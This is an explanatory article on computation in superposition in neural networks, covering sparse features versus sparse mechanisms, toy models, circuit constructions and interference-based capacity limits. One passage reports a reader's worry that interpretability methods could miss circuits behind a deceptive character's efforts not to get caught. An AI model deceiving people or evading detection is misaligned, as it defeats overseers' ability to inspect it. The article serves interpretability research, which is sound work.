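# Why networks that compute in superposition should use few mechanisms per input, even when their features are dense

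## Features, mechanisms and two kinds of sparsity

A neural network is a program made of numbers that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from those numbers which algorithm a trained network runs. This is hard in language models because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A widely used explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and the representations overlap. The overlap causes errors, which stay tolerable only if most of what overlaps is inactive on any given input. Most of the literature assumes that the properties must be mostly inactive. According to a more recent argument, it is the parts of the network that perform the computation that must be mostly inactive, and the properties can be present nearly all the time.

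### One small layer

In a layer with two neurons, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the work below, that function is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The two outputs are the layer's activations. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed after training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likens activations to a model's thoughts and points out that reading those thoughts does not explain the computation that produced them. Explaining the computation requires looking at the weights.

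Two activations are also the coordinates of an arrow in a plane. Suppose the network adds the arrow (1, 0) when a text is in French and the arrow (0, 1) when it mentions a dog. A French text that mentions a dog then gives (1, 1). A neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 0) computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which is the correct value for "French", and the result would be the same if the text didn't mention a dog. The arrows are at right angles, so neither affects the reading of the other.

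Such a property is a feature, and its arrow is the feature's direction. "Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper was written with the third in mind but does not commit to it. A looser definition is enough for this argument: a feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. A feature is dense if it is non-zero on a large share of inputs and sparse if it is non-zero on few.

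Suppose we add a third feature, "mentions a price", to the same two neurons. Its arrow can't be perpendicular to both of the others, because all three lie in a plane. If the new arrow is (0.6, 0.8), a text that mentions a price but is not in French produces an unwanted reading of 0.6 on the French neuron, which is called interference. A bias of −0.6 would cancel it, but would also lower the reading for a French text from 1 to 0.4. The bias would also be too small whenever the text had another feature that raises the French neuron's reading, because the combined interference would exceed 0.6.

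Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds the condition that some decoder must be able to read each feature back to within a stated error, because overlapping directions that can't be told apart store nothing. Two dimensions leave little room for superposition, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes the idea plausible for large networks.

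### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and their co-authors, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether training would find such an arrangement unaided. They built the smallest network that could show it. The input x is a list of n features. A weight matrix W squeezes it into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

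Training pushes x′ towards x, and the loss gives more weight to errors on more important features. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on the sparsity S. On dense data it represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

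The pentagon shows why sparsity mattered. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is on by itself, with value 1, leaks about 0.31 into each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 into each of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative leaks, and a small negative bias removes the positive ones. If two features with a third between them are on, the absent one in the middle receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.62, while the two that are present each read 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. The read-out is wrong because the absent feature reads higher than the present ones. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are on together in only about 8% of inputs, so training can tolerate errors on those cases, but on dense data all five are on in every input.

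Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off exactly in a smaller case. Two features, each present independently with probability p, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The read-out fails only when both are present, and the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.1 its error is 0.02, compared with 0.1. Features that are common but rarely occur together can share a dimension in this way with little error, so even for storage, a feature's frequency is only a proxy for how often it occurs together with others.

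Elhage and colleagues concluded that "sparsity is necessary for superposition to occur". They had built sparsity into their toy model's data because features in the real world seemed to be sparse. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and no dog's head, and most tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) do not refer to Martin Luther King. They also said it was very unclear what carries over from the toy model to real networks.

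Thinking about superposition in terms of features was fairly new at the time. According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Chris Olah and colleagues hypothesized in 2020 that networks use the same neurons for several circuits so as to learn as many circuits as possible. After 2022, researchers mostly described superposition in terms of feature directions, and both their theories and their tools assumed sparsity. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it, balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on the total activation of the dictionary entries. A transcoder applies the same assumption to a step of computation. It learns to imitate what a layer does to its input, using a wide set of simple units of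 which only a few are active at once.

### Counting features and counting mechanisms

A mechanism is a part of the network's weights that performs one step or function of its algorithm. It is active on an input if removing it would change the network's output on that input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply a similar test to the pieces into which they split a small language model. They assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since a network that did would have no separable parts to find. Weights can be inactive because they read from directions in which the current activations have no component, so that they multiply zeros, or because they feed a neuron whose ReLU is off.

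Let s be the number of features active on an input and z the number of mechanisms active on it. For a language model, an input is one token in its context.

In the 2022 toy model, the number of active features equals the number of active mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) both take the model's mechanisms to be the single columns of W, one for each feature. A column is used only when its feature is present, and deleting the other columns hardly changes the output. So whenever Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, they made the mechanisms sparser by exactly as much, and their results cannot show which kind of sparsity a larger network would need. The toy model also provides no evidence about circuits in superposition. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) observes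 that the model's features are in superposition but its circuits are not, because each weight serves only one circuit.

In ordinary language, the number of active features, s, can differ from the number of active mechanisms, z. Braun and colleagues study the sentence "The princess lost her crown", in which the model has to predict "her" after "lost". Removing one small component of the weights changed the model's top prediction to "his". If that sentence appeared in a long story about the princess, four properties would hold at every word: the text is in English, it is a narrative, it is in the past tense, and its main character is female. A network that tracks these properties would have four features on throughout. The mechanism that turns "female" into "her" or "she" is needed only where a pronoun may come next, perhaps at one word in twenty. If the network also tracked the century, the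 narrator's tone and the season, s would rise by three at every word, but z would rise only at words where some mechanism acted on those properties.

The average of s over all inputs is the sum of the features' frequencies. A thousand features that are each on for 1% of inputs give an average s of 10. Adding fifty that are each on for 80% of inputs raises the average to 50, even though 95% of the features are still sparse. The average of z is likewise the sum of the mechanisms' frequencies, and the arithmetic implies no relation between the two sums.

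### The thesis and its condition

The claim under examination is that if a network runs many more computations than it has room to run separately, z must be small, but s need not be.

A layer of 1,000 neurons can give ten neurons each to a hundred small computations. All hundred can then run at once without interfering with one another, so z does not need to be small. A reason to keep z small arises when the same layer has to perform several hundred or several thousand such computations, so that each neuron belongs to many of them. This is computation in superposition, which *Circuits in Superposition 2* defines as representing features in superposition and using them to perform more computations than there are neurons, over several layers.

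The thesis comes from *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that a later post corrects. It describes how to pack many small networks, or circuits, into one large network, provided that only a few of them receive a non-zero input at a time. It adds that the representations inside the small networks "don't have to be sparse or linear". The condition limits how many circuits are active at once, but not how densely an active circuit uses its own few dimensions. The later post lists the same condition among its assumptions and calls it "just the standard sparsity condition for superposition", although the standard condition was about features rather than circuits.

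One working example with dense features is enough to show that s need not be small. Showing that z must be small is much harder, because the argument has to cover every way of building the network, or at least every way that training is likely to find. Whether real networks meet this condition is a separate question. *Circuits in Superposition* acknowledges that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the way that would make sparsely active circuits worth learning.

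Although s need not be small, it still has a limit. The 2022 result, in which the network did not keep five independent dense features in two dimensions, still holds for storage. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear read-out that has to cope with every combination of s active features needs a width that grows almost as s², while a slower decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to s, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. A network can also give a dense feature its own dimension, as the toy model did with its two most important features. The thesis is compatible with all of this. It allows features that are on for most inputs and an s many times larger than z, but it does not allow every feature in superposition to be on at once.

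Many researchers would instead say that superposition depends on sparse features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), which proves lower bounds on the number of neurons such computation needs, calls feature sparsity "a prerequisite for superposition" and a foundational assumption of all work on the subject. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also treats the sparse activation of features as the basis of superposition. Adler and Shavit's reason is that without sparsity the nearly perpendicular vectors would interfere too much to be read reliably, but that reason concerns storage. Their model of computation doesn't separate the number of active features, s, from the number of active mechanisms, z, either. Their network computes a long list of ANDs, each true when two particular input features are both present, and at most v features may be present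 at once. Since v features form only v(v − 1)/2 pairs, no more than that many ANDs can be true together if no pair appears twice in the list. With v = 4 the limit is six, however long the list. Capping s therefore also caps z, and what they prove under that assumption is consistent with either cap being the one that computation in superposition requires.

Some researchers who build sparse autoencoders have also questioned whether a sparse description suits everything in a network's activations. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that part of the content is dense, confined to a few dimensions and important to the computation. They test this by adding a small dense channel to a sparse autoencoder, alongside its dictionary.

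In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader questioned the other half of the thesis too. The reader guessed that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind a deceptive character's efforts not to get caught, are useful on many tokens, and worried that a method built on rarely active components would miss them. The reply was that the method had found a mechanism that the model uses on nearly every token, one that attends to the previous token, but that trouble would start if many circuits in the same layer were all in use at every position. That is a concession about the method, but it also fits the thesis, because each mechanism that is always active adds one to z, and a network can tolerate some of those but not thousands.

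## How one network can hold more circuits than it has room for

The toy model of 2022 stores features and reads them back, but it computes nothing new from them. Sparse features can only be distinguished from sparse mechanisms in a network that computes with shared neurons. Researchers have designed such networks on paper, choosing the weights instead of training them. The first designs computed logic gates, where a mechanism is hard to tell apart from the feature it produces. Later designs run whole small networks, in which mechanisms and features can be distinguished.

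### Logic gates that share neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni and three co-authors, studies the task of computing the AND of every pair of n Boolean features, each 0 or 1. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would need about 50 million neurons.

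In their more efficient layer, each neuron reads a random selection of the features. It adds them up and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two of them are on. No neuron represents a particular pair, but averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both feature 17 and feature 42 shows whether both are on.

Suppose there are 500,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with a probability of 1%. About 50 neurons then read both features 17 and 42. If only those two features are on, all 50 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. Each additional feature that is on adds 1 to the output of about 1% of these neurons, so three more raise the average to about 1.03. If 17 is on and 42 is off, the same three features raise the average from 0 to about 0.03. Errors of that size do no harm, so 500,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 50 million. With 300 other features on,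 the error would be about 3, too large to tell whether 17 and 42 are both on.

For a fixed number of active features, the width this layer needs grows only as a power of log n. If the input features are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √n according to the paper's theorem (the abstract gives n to the power 2/3). Both growth rates are for very large n. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which for a million features is about 25 billion. The theorem proves that neurons can be shared in this way, but it can't be used to estimate how many a real network would need.

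A single layer of ANDs also doesn't show how to compute over several layers. The logic is easy to extend, since an AND and its two inputs are enough to build any two-input gate. XOR, for instance, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). But small errors in one layer's outputs become errors in the next layer's inputs, and they can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and his co-authors therefore put a correction layer after each computing layer. It reads every feature, writes it as +1 or −1 onto a random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, so a neuron that should hold 1 but holds 1.2 returns to 1. ReLUs can do this rounding because 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is exactly 0 for any x below 1/3 and exactly 1 for any x above 2/3, and shifted copies of it form a staircase.

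With these corrections, a network of width D can run a Boolean circuit about D^1.5 gates wide, using two network layers for each layer of gates. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on s, a width of 10,000 gives about a million gates per circuit layer. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most s features are on at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this deep version is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. They also describe Adler and Shavit's alternative, in which each layer recovers the exact Boolean values before passing them on, so no error accumulates.

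Each gate in these designs outputs exactly one feature. When that feature is off, the gate outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the next layer, so a layer with five active features also has five active gates. The proofs assume that few features are active, but they would be just as valid if they assumed that few gates are active, so we can't tell from them which of the two has to be sparse. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* lists the need for sparse features as a limitation, and leaves open whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

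### From gates to small networks

In *Circuits in Superposition* (October 2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel replaced the Boolean paper's gates with small networks. Each circuit has several layers and its own weights, and can perform any task. When a circuit runs, all its neurons may be active at once, so one active mechanism can come with many active features.

The large network had a residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Each circuit received a random low-dimensional slice of the stream. Several of the large network's neurons held copies of each circuit neuron, and the network averaged these copies to recover the circuit neuron's value. Averaging reduces the error from collisions, because when two active circuits share a neuron, its value is wrong for both, but most of the other copies are still right.

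The design failed over several layers. In the comments, a reader who redid the calculation got the same noise as Bushnaq and Mendel for one layer, but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. The random slices all overlap a little, so an active circuit sends a faint signal into every idle one. The idle circuits' weights still process this signal and write the results back into the shared stream. With thousands of idle circuits, these results add up, and the next layer starts with more noise.

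A corrected construction appeared in June 2025. It drops the residual stream, lays the circuits out differently and relies on the flat part of the ReLU to stop noise in idle circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote in a notice added to the original post that the mistake does not change its broad conclusions very much.

### Laying out the circuits

The large network in the corrected version has L layers of D neurons. Each of the T circuits has L layers of d neurons, and together the circuits have more neurons per layer than the network does (Td > D). The circuits' weights are given in advance, and the designer chooses only the large network's weights.

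The designer first divides each layer of the large network into d blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a network neuron, which matters because they are usually active together. Each circuit neuron has r copies in its block, each on a different network neuron. Two different circuits may share at most one network neuron per block.

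A small example has d = 2, D = 8 and r = 2. The first block consists of neurons n1 to n4 and the second of n5 to n8. Six circuits fit:

| Circuit | Copies of its first neuron | Copies of its second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n1, n2 | n5, n6 |
| 2 | n3, n4 | n7, n8 |
| 3 | n1, n3 | n5, n7 |
| 4 | n2, n4 | n6, n8 |
| 5 | n1, n4 | n5, n8 |
| 6 | n2, n3 | n6, n7 |

Twelve circuit neurons now share eight network neurons. Suppose only circuit 1 is active, and its two neurons have the values 1 and 0.5. Then n1 and n2 hold 1, n5 and n6 hold 0.5, and the rest hold 0. Averaging the copies of each circuit 1 neuron recovers 1 and 0.5 exactly. Circuit 2 shares no network neurons with circuit 1, so its averages are both 0. Circuit 3 shares n1 and n5 with circuit 1, so its averages are 0.5 and 0.25, half of circuit 1's values, even though circuit 3 is inactive. Circuits 4, 5 and 6 get the same averages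 as circuit 3.

If circuits 1 and 3 are both active, each with a first value of 1, their contributions add up to 2 on n1, while n2 and n3 hold 1 and n4 holds 0. Circuit 1 then reads 1.5 instead of 1. Circuit 5 averages n1 and n4, circuit 6 averages n2 and n3, and both read 1. These two circuits are idle, but their first neurons look exactly like those of active circuits, so even two active circuits can be too many when each neuron has two copies.

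If each circuit has r copies, an active circuit can pass at most 1/r of its value to any other circuit, so more copies help. But each circuit then uses up r(r − 1)/2 pairs of places in a block, and no two circuits may use the same pair. A block of four places has six pairs, which is why the example stops at six circuits. For larger layers, the June 2025 method spaces the copies at equal distances and picks the distances by their prime factors. With three copies, for example, the places 0, 5, 10 and the places 0, 7, 14 share only place 0. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the construction with hand-coded weights, using 1,000 neurons, circuits of width 4 and six copies. Counting pairs gives an upper limit of 2,075 circuits for those sizes, and the method found places for 557.

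The designer also reshuffles the places from layer to layer. Otherwise the same circuits would share neurons in every layer, and noise that leaked from circuit 1 into circuit 3 would leak straight back. In the next layer of the example, circuit 1 might move to the places of circuit 5, and circuit 3 to those of circuit 6, so that they no longer share a neuron. The construction's designers didn't notice that they needed this step until they wrote the code.

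### One matrix as a sum of circuits

Two matrices describe the layout for each circuit t. The embedding matrix Eₜ has a 1 wherever a network neuron carries a copy of a circuit neuron, and zeros elsewhere. It copies the circuit's d values to their places among the D neurons. The unembedding matrix Uₜ reads them back by averaging, so it is Eₜ transposed and divided by r. If wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, the large network's weight matrix for layer l is

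W(l) = Σₜ Eₜ(l) · wₜ(l) · Uₜ(l − 1)

From right to left, each term in the sum reads the circuit's values from the previous layer, performs the circuit's own step on them and copies the results to the circuit's places in the new layer. The large network then applies its ReLU. Because the embedding copies values without changing their signs, applying the ReLU to the copies gives the same result as applying it inside the circuit. A circuit alone in the network would therefore run without error.

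Suppose the first neuron of circuit 1 in the next layer adds half of the circuit's first value to its second value. With the example values of 1 and 0.5, the result should be 1. In the large network, both neurons that carry this result weight n1 and n2 by 0.25 each and n5 and n6 by 0.5 each, so each neuron computes 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.

The formula applies from the second layer onward. The designer can arrange the inputs to the first layer so that every circuit's first step is computed exactly, before any sharing begins. The designer can't do this for later layers, because their inputs are whatever the previous layer produced. A toy model with a single layer of computation therefore avoids the main difficulty.

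A single entry of W can contain contributions from several circuits, so circuit 1 corresponds to one term in the sum, a matrix the same size as W, rather than to a particular set of weights. Removing circuit 1 means subtracting that matrix from W. A circuit is an active mechanism on an input if subtracting its term would change the output by more than the noise. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that if the weights of real networks are also sums of this kind, the individual terms might be recoverable from a trained network.

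Circuits don't have to line up with the layers of the large network. A circuit's neuron could be spread over neurons in several layers, and a single layer would then contain partial results that make little sense on their own. Circuits can also run in series, with one taking another's output as its input. The construction takes the list of circuits as given, so it doesn't determine when two small networks in series count as one deeper network. The number of active mechanisms depends on this distinction, since a chain of five small networks could count as five mechanisms or one.

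### What the circuits have to be like

The June 2025 construction rests on four stated assumptions. Only a few circuits may be active on any input, with z far below D/d. An idle circuit's neurons must all be at zero. A small disturbance to an idle circuit in one layer must leave it at zero in the next. Finally, the weights of different circuits must be uncorrelated.

The limit on z is the mechanism sparsity that the thesis is about. For the extreme case, z = 1, Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) gives a construction with no error.

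Robustness to noise takes some care to arrange, as the circuits in *Rotations in Superposition* show. Each of them was meant to turn a two-dimensional arrow by a fixed angle in every layer. A plain rotation is not robust, because it turns a small stray arrow into another small stray arrow and hands it on. The experimenters therefore added an on-indicator α to each circuit, which is 1 if the circuit is in use and 0 if it is not. If x′ is a coordinate of the rotated arrow, the circuit computes

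ReLU(x′ + 2α − 1) − α

With α = 1 this is ReLU(x′ + 1) − 1, which equals x′ because the arrow's length is at most 1. With α = 0 the ReLU receives x′ − 1, so a small stray x′ produces 0. A step function made of two ReLUs protects the indicator as well, by sending any value below 0.25 to 0 and any value above 0.75 to 1. Two of the circuit's four neurons only carry this signal. The same method can make other circuits output 0 when idle, but it requires some extra width.

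The assumption of uncorrelated weights matters because leaks from unrelated circuits tend to cancel, while leaks from similar circuits add up. The rotation circuits violated it, since they all handled their on-indicators with the same weights. The experimenters therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. They built the large matrix from a shared part, which carries the average and is balanced so that leaks between different circuits average out to zero, plus one term for each circuit's deviation. If real circuits resemble one another, their weights may follow this form more closely than the simpler formula.

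The test also showed that the construction works only if active circuits don't amplify noise relative to their signal, a condition missing from the earlier list. If a circuit doubled the relative error in every layer, a 1% error would exceed the signal after seven layers. A rotation meets this condition because it turns the error along with the arrow and stretches neither. Even so, most of the 557 circuits worked well for only the first two or three rotations, because noise also kept arriving from the other circuits.

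None of these conditions limits how many of its neurons an active circuit may use, so the representations inside a circuit don't have to be sparse. Bushnaq and Mendel add that these representations don't have to be one-dimensional either. When a rotation circuit is running, both coordinates of the arrow are non-zero at almost every angle. Neither coordinate means much by itself, because the circuit represents a position on a circle. If three circuits of width 50 are running and each uses all its dimensions, z is 3 and s is 150.

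This separates the two counts but does not yet produce many dense features. Because the neurons of an idle circuit are at zero, a feature inside a circuit can't be on more often than the circuit is. If the circuit runs on 1% of inputs, each of its 50 features is non-zero on at most 1% of inputs, so all of them are sparse. The construction allows dense features only inside a circuit that runs nearly all the time, and each such circuit adds 1 to z and up to 50 to s. The story about the princess is different because the circuit that picks the pronoun would keep receiving a non-zero input that it has to ignore. The designers say that a similar but more complicated construction would work without assuming that idle circuits are at zero.

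### No superposition in parameter space

The six circuits in the example have more neurons in total than the large network, but fewer weights. Each circuit has four weights per layer, which makes 24 in total, while the large matrix has 64. Bushnaq and Mendel say that in general a network can't perform more distinct operations than it has parameters, so there is no superposition in parameter space. They argue from information theory that specifying an operation takes some minimum number of bits, and the parameters have to hold the bits for all the operations together.

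Adler and Shavit prove a limit of this kind for pairwise logical operations, where computing m′ outputs takes on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. One way to explain the logarithm is to count the orders in which the outputs could appear. If a network must be able to output 1,000 given ANDs in any order we choose, its weights must hold enough information to specify one of 1,000! orders, which is about 8,500 bits.

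The limit counts only distinct operations, meaning those that have to be specified independently of one another. For a large enough n, the layer that computes the AND of every pair has more outputs than weights, since the number of pairs grows as n² and the number of weights only slightly faster than n. Hänni and his co-authors also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. Neither result breaks the limit, because "the AND of every pair" is a single short instruction. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and that a particular function can require fewer resources.

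Language models may benefit from this when they memorise facts. *Rotations in Superposition* gives the example of two facts, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris. Both look-ups return "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for them and for every other sequence that ends in that word. This one general mechanism would replace many separate look-ups and be active more often than any of them. The suggestion is speculative, and training toy models to test it had only begun when the paper was written.

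The number of parameters limits T, the number of circuits a network contains, but not z. A circuit that runs on every input takes as many bits to specify as one that runs on one input in a thousand. So if most mechanisms have to be inactive most of the time, the reason must be interference.

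## Why interference limits the number of active mechanisms

Idle circuits add noise in a network that computes, and the amount depends on how many other circuits are active. This doesn't happen in a network that only stores values, because an idle circuit's value is zero and so doesn't interfere with the others.

### Leaks from active circuits

In the June 2025 construction, any two circuits share at most one of the D/d network neurons in a block. If they share one, each circuit reads 1/r of the other's value, where r is the number of copies.

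The typical leak depends on how often two circuits overlap. Each of one circuit's r copies has a probability of r ÷ (D/d) of landing on one of the other circuit's r places, so the two overlap with a probability of about r²d/D. The squared leak is 1/r² if they overlap and 0 if they don't, so it averages d/D. The number of copies cancels out because extra copies make leaks smaller but more frequent. In the earlier example with eight neurons and six circuits, circuit 1 leaked half its value into four of the other five circuits and nothing into the fifth. The average squared leak was therefore 0.2, fairly close to the d/D of 0.25 for such a small layer.

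If z circuits are active and their outputs are uncorrelated, the squared leaks add up to about zd/D. An idle circuit then receives noise of about √(zd/D) as a fraction of an active circuit's signal, which is called the overlap error. An active circuit receives the same kind of noise from the other z − 1 active circuits. With D = 4,096, d = 8 and z = 4, the overlap error is √(32/4,096), or about 9%.

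The total number of circuits, T, does not appear in this formula. If the network only had to store the circuits' values and read them back once, this would be the only error.

### Noise that comes back through idle circuits

The network's weight matrix is a sum of T terms, one per circuit, and all of them apply to every input. In the next layer, an idle circuit's weights still multiply the 9% noise and add the result to the input of every network neuron that carries one of the circuit's copies.

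If only idle circuits use a neuron, its ReLU blocks their noise. Idle circuits are robust to small disturbances, so the neuron's total input is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs 0. If an active circuit also uses the neuron, its signal makes the total input positive, and the ReLU passes on the idle circuits' noise along with the signal.

An active circuit shares neurons with many idle ones. Each idle circuit has a squared noise of about zd/D, of which an average fraction d/D reaches the active circuit. Nearly all T circuits are idle, so the contributions add up to

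T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

The propagation error is the square root of this. It equals the overlap error multiplied by √(Td/D), so it is the larger of the two whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network does (Td > D) and therefore have to share them.

It first appears in layer 2, because the designer can arrange the inputs so that the circuits start without noise. After that, each active circuit keeps the noise it has and receives a new batch in every layer. The batches are roughly independent because the designer reshuffles the circuits' places, so their squares add up, and the error in layer l is about

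√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

The noise in idle circuits doesn't build up this way, because the ReLU clears most of it in every layer and new leaks of about the same size replace it.

Suppose the layer of 4,096 neurons holds 2,048 circuits of width 8, four times as many as would fit on separate neurons. With four circuits active, the error in an active circuit is at most about 9% of the signal in layer 1, 18% in layer 2 and 35% in layer 5. With sixteen active, these limits double, reaching 71% in layer 5.

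Without the flat part of the ReLU, idle circuits would also pass noise to one another, and the error would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer. With 2,048 circuits, that factor is 2, so a 9% error would exceed the signal after four layers.

### How many circuits fit

The noise becomes as large as the signal when zTd²/D² reaches 1. For typical errors, the capacity is therefore

T ≈ D²/(zd²)

The circuits have Td² weights per layer and the network has D², so the formula limits the circuits to at most 1/z as many weights as the network. At z = 1 this is the same limit that the number of parameters imposes, and each doubling of z halves the limit.

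A stricter requirement is that every circuit work on every input. Four active circuits out of 2,048 can be chosen in about 730 billion ways, and some of those combinations will be unlucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as the designers assume for this estimate, the largest of n errors is about √(2 log n) times the typical one. Here log n is roughly z log T, so the squared error gains another factor of z as well as a logarithm. Leaving out the logarithm gives the capacity for worst-case errors:

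T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

Counting copies gives the same formula. In the worst case, an idle circuit shares neurons with all z active circuits and receives z/r of a full signal, so r, the number of copies per circuit, must exceed z. But more copies leave room for fewer circuits. By the earlier count of pairs, a block of D/d places holds roughly (D/d)²/r² circuits, which is about D²/(z²d²) when r is close to z.

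With D = 4,096 and d = 8, separate neurons would hold 512 circuits however many were active. The formulas for shared neurons give:

| Active circuits (z) | Capacity for typical errors | Capacity for worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 23 | 11,398 | 496 |
| 512 | 512 | 1 |

For worst-case errors, sharing neurons stops letting the network hold more circuits when D²/(z²d²) falls to D/d, which happens at z = √(D/d), or about 23. For typical errors, this happens at z = D/d, or 512, when as many circuits are active as separate neurons could hold in total.

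Training minimises average error, so the formula for typical errors is probably the better guide to a trained network. By that formula, a network with 100 active circuits could still hold about 2,600 circuits in total, five times as many as it could if each circuit had separate neurons. So a "small" z may be quite large in a wide network.

These capacities are overestimates, because they leave out constants and logarithms and allow the noise to be as large as the signal. With 16,384 circuits and four active, the typical error is 50% in layer 2 and reaches 100% by layer 5. Keeping the layer 2 error to 10% would reduce the capacity to about 650 circuits, not much more than the 512 that fit on separate neurons. Putting √(2 log n) back into the worst-case calculation also lowers the capacity at z = 4 from 16,384 to about 1,200, and the break-even point from 23 active circuits to about 7. The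 formulas are more reliable for predicting how capacity changes with z than for predicting how many circuits a particular network can hold.

The designers estimate that a layer can store the values of about (1/d)·e^(D/(8zd)) circuits if it doesn't have to compute with them. With four circuits active, that is about 1.1 million circuits for 4,096 neurons and about 10 trillion for 8,192. The same doubling of width raises the worst-case capacity for computation only from 16,384 circuits to 65,536. So the number of features a network can store is a poor guide to how many computations it can perform on them.

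### Active circuits and non-zero features

Both capacity formulas depend on z but not on the number of features that are non-zero inside an active circuit. Neurons of the same circuit are in different blocks and never interfere, and the derivation already allows for all d of them being on. If only one neuron in eight is on, the noise may be lower than the formulas predict, but the construction doesn't rely on that.

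The width of the circuits matters because the worst-case capacity is (D/(zd))², where zd is the total number of neurons in the active circuits. Sixteen active circuits of width 8 and two of width 64 both have 128 neurons, so both give a capacity of 1,024 circuits. Merging the active mechanisms into a few very wide ones therefore doesn't avoid the limit. The features inside the active circuits can't outnumber the circuits' neurons, so the formulas also limit the number of those features.

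These limits do not apply to features that have their own neurons. Suppose 100 features are on for nearly every input and the network gives each its own neuron, leaving 3,996 for the circuits. With four circuits active (z = 4), the worst-case capacity falls from 16,384 to about 15,600. If the network instead kept 100 more circuits active, z would be 104 and the capacity would fall to 24. This comparison is the clearest numerical support for the thesis, but it ignores that a circuit reading one of these dense features would receive a non-zero input even while idle.

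### Is a small z necessary?

The derivation assumes that z is small. It shows that a small z is enough for one design to work, and that this design fails when z is large. Another design might work better when z is large.

The Boolean designs have the same limitation. In the single layer of ANDs from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, the error bound scales as s²/√width when one feature of a pair is on, and as s³/width when neither is. Keeping the first bound constant with ten times as many active features would require up to 10,000 times the width. For the deep version, Shi and colleagues give a width that grows as s². Adler and Shavit can extend their design to v active features, but this multiplies the width by about v·2^v and a logarithmic factor. At ten active features, s² is 100 and v·2^v is 10,240. The comparison is loose because the designs have different guarantees,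 but it suggests that much of the extra width needed for more active features depends on the design.

Showing that a small z is necessary would require a lower bound, meaning a proof that covers every possible design. For the overlap error, something close to this exists. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider F features that share D dimensions, each with a linear read-out scaled to return 1 for its own feature. Whatever the directions, the squared leak between two features is on average at least

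(F − D)/(D(F − 1))

The proof uses an F × F table of every read-out's response to every feature. This table is a matrix of rank at most D whose diagonal entries add up to F, so its squared entries must add up to at least F²/D. The squared diagonal entries contribute only F, so leaks must make up the rest. The pentagon in the 2022 toy model reaches this minimum exactly. Its leaks of 0.31 and −0.81 have an average square of 0.375, which matches the formula's value of 3/(2 × 4).

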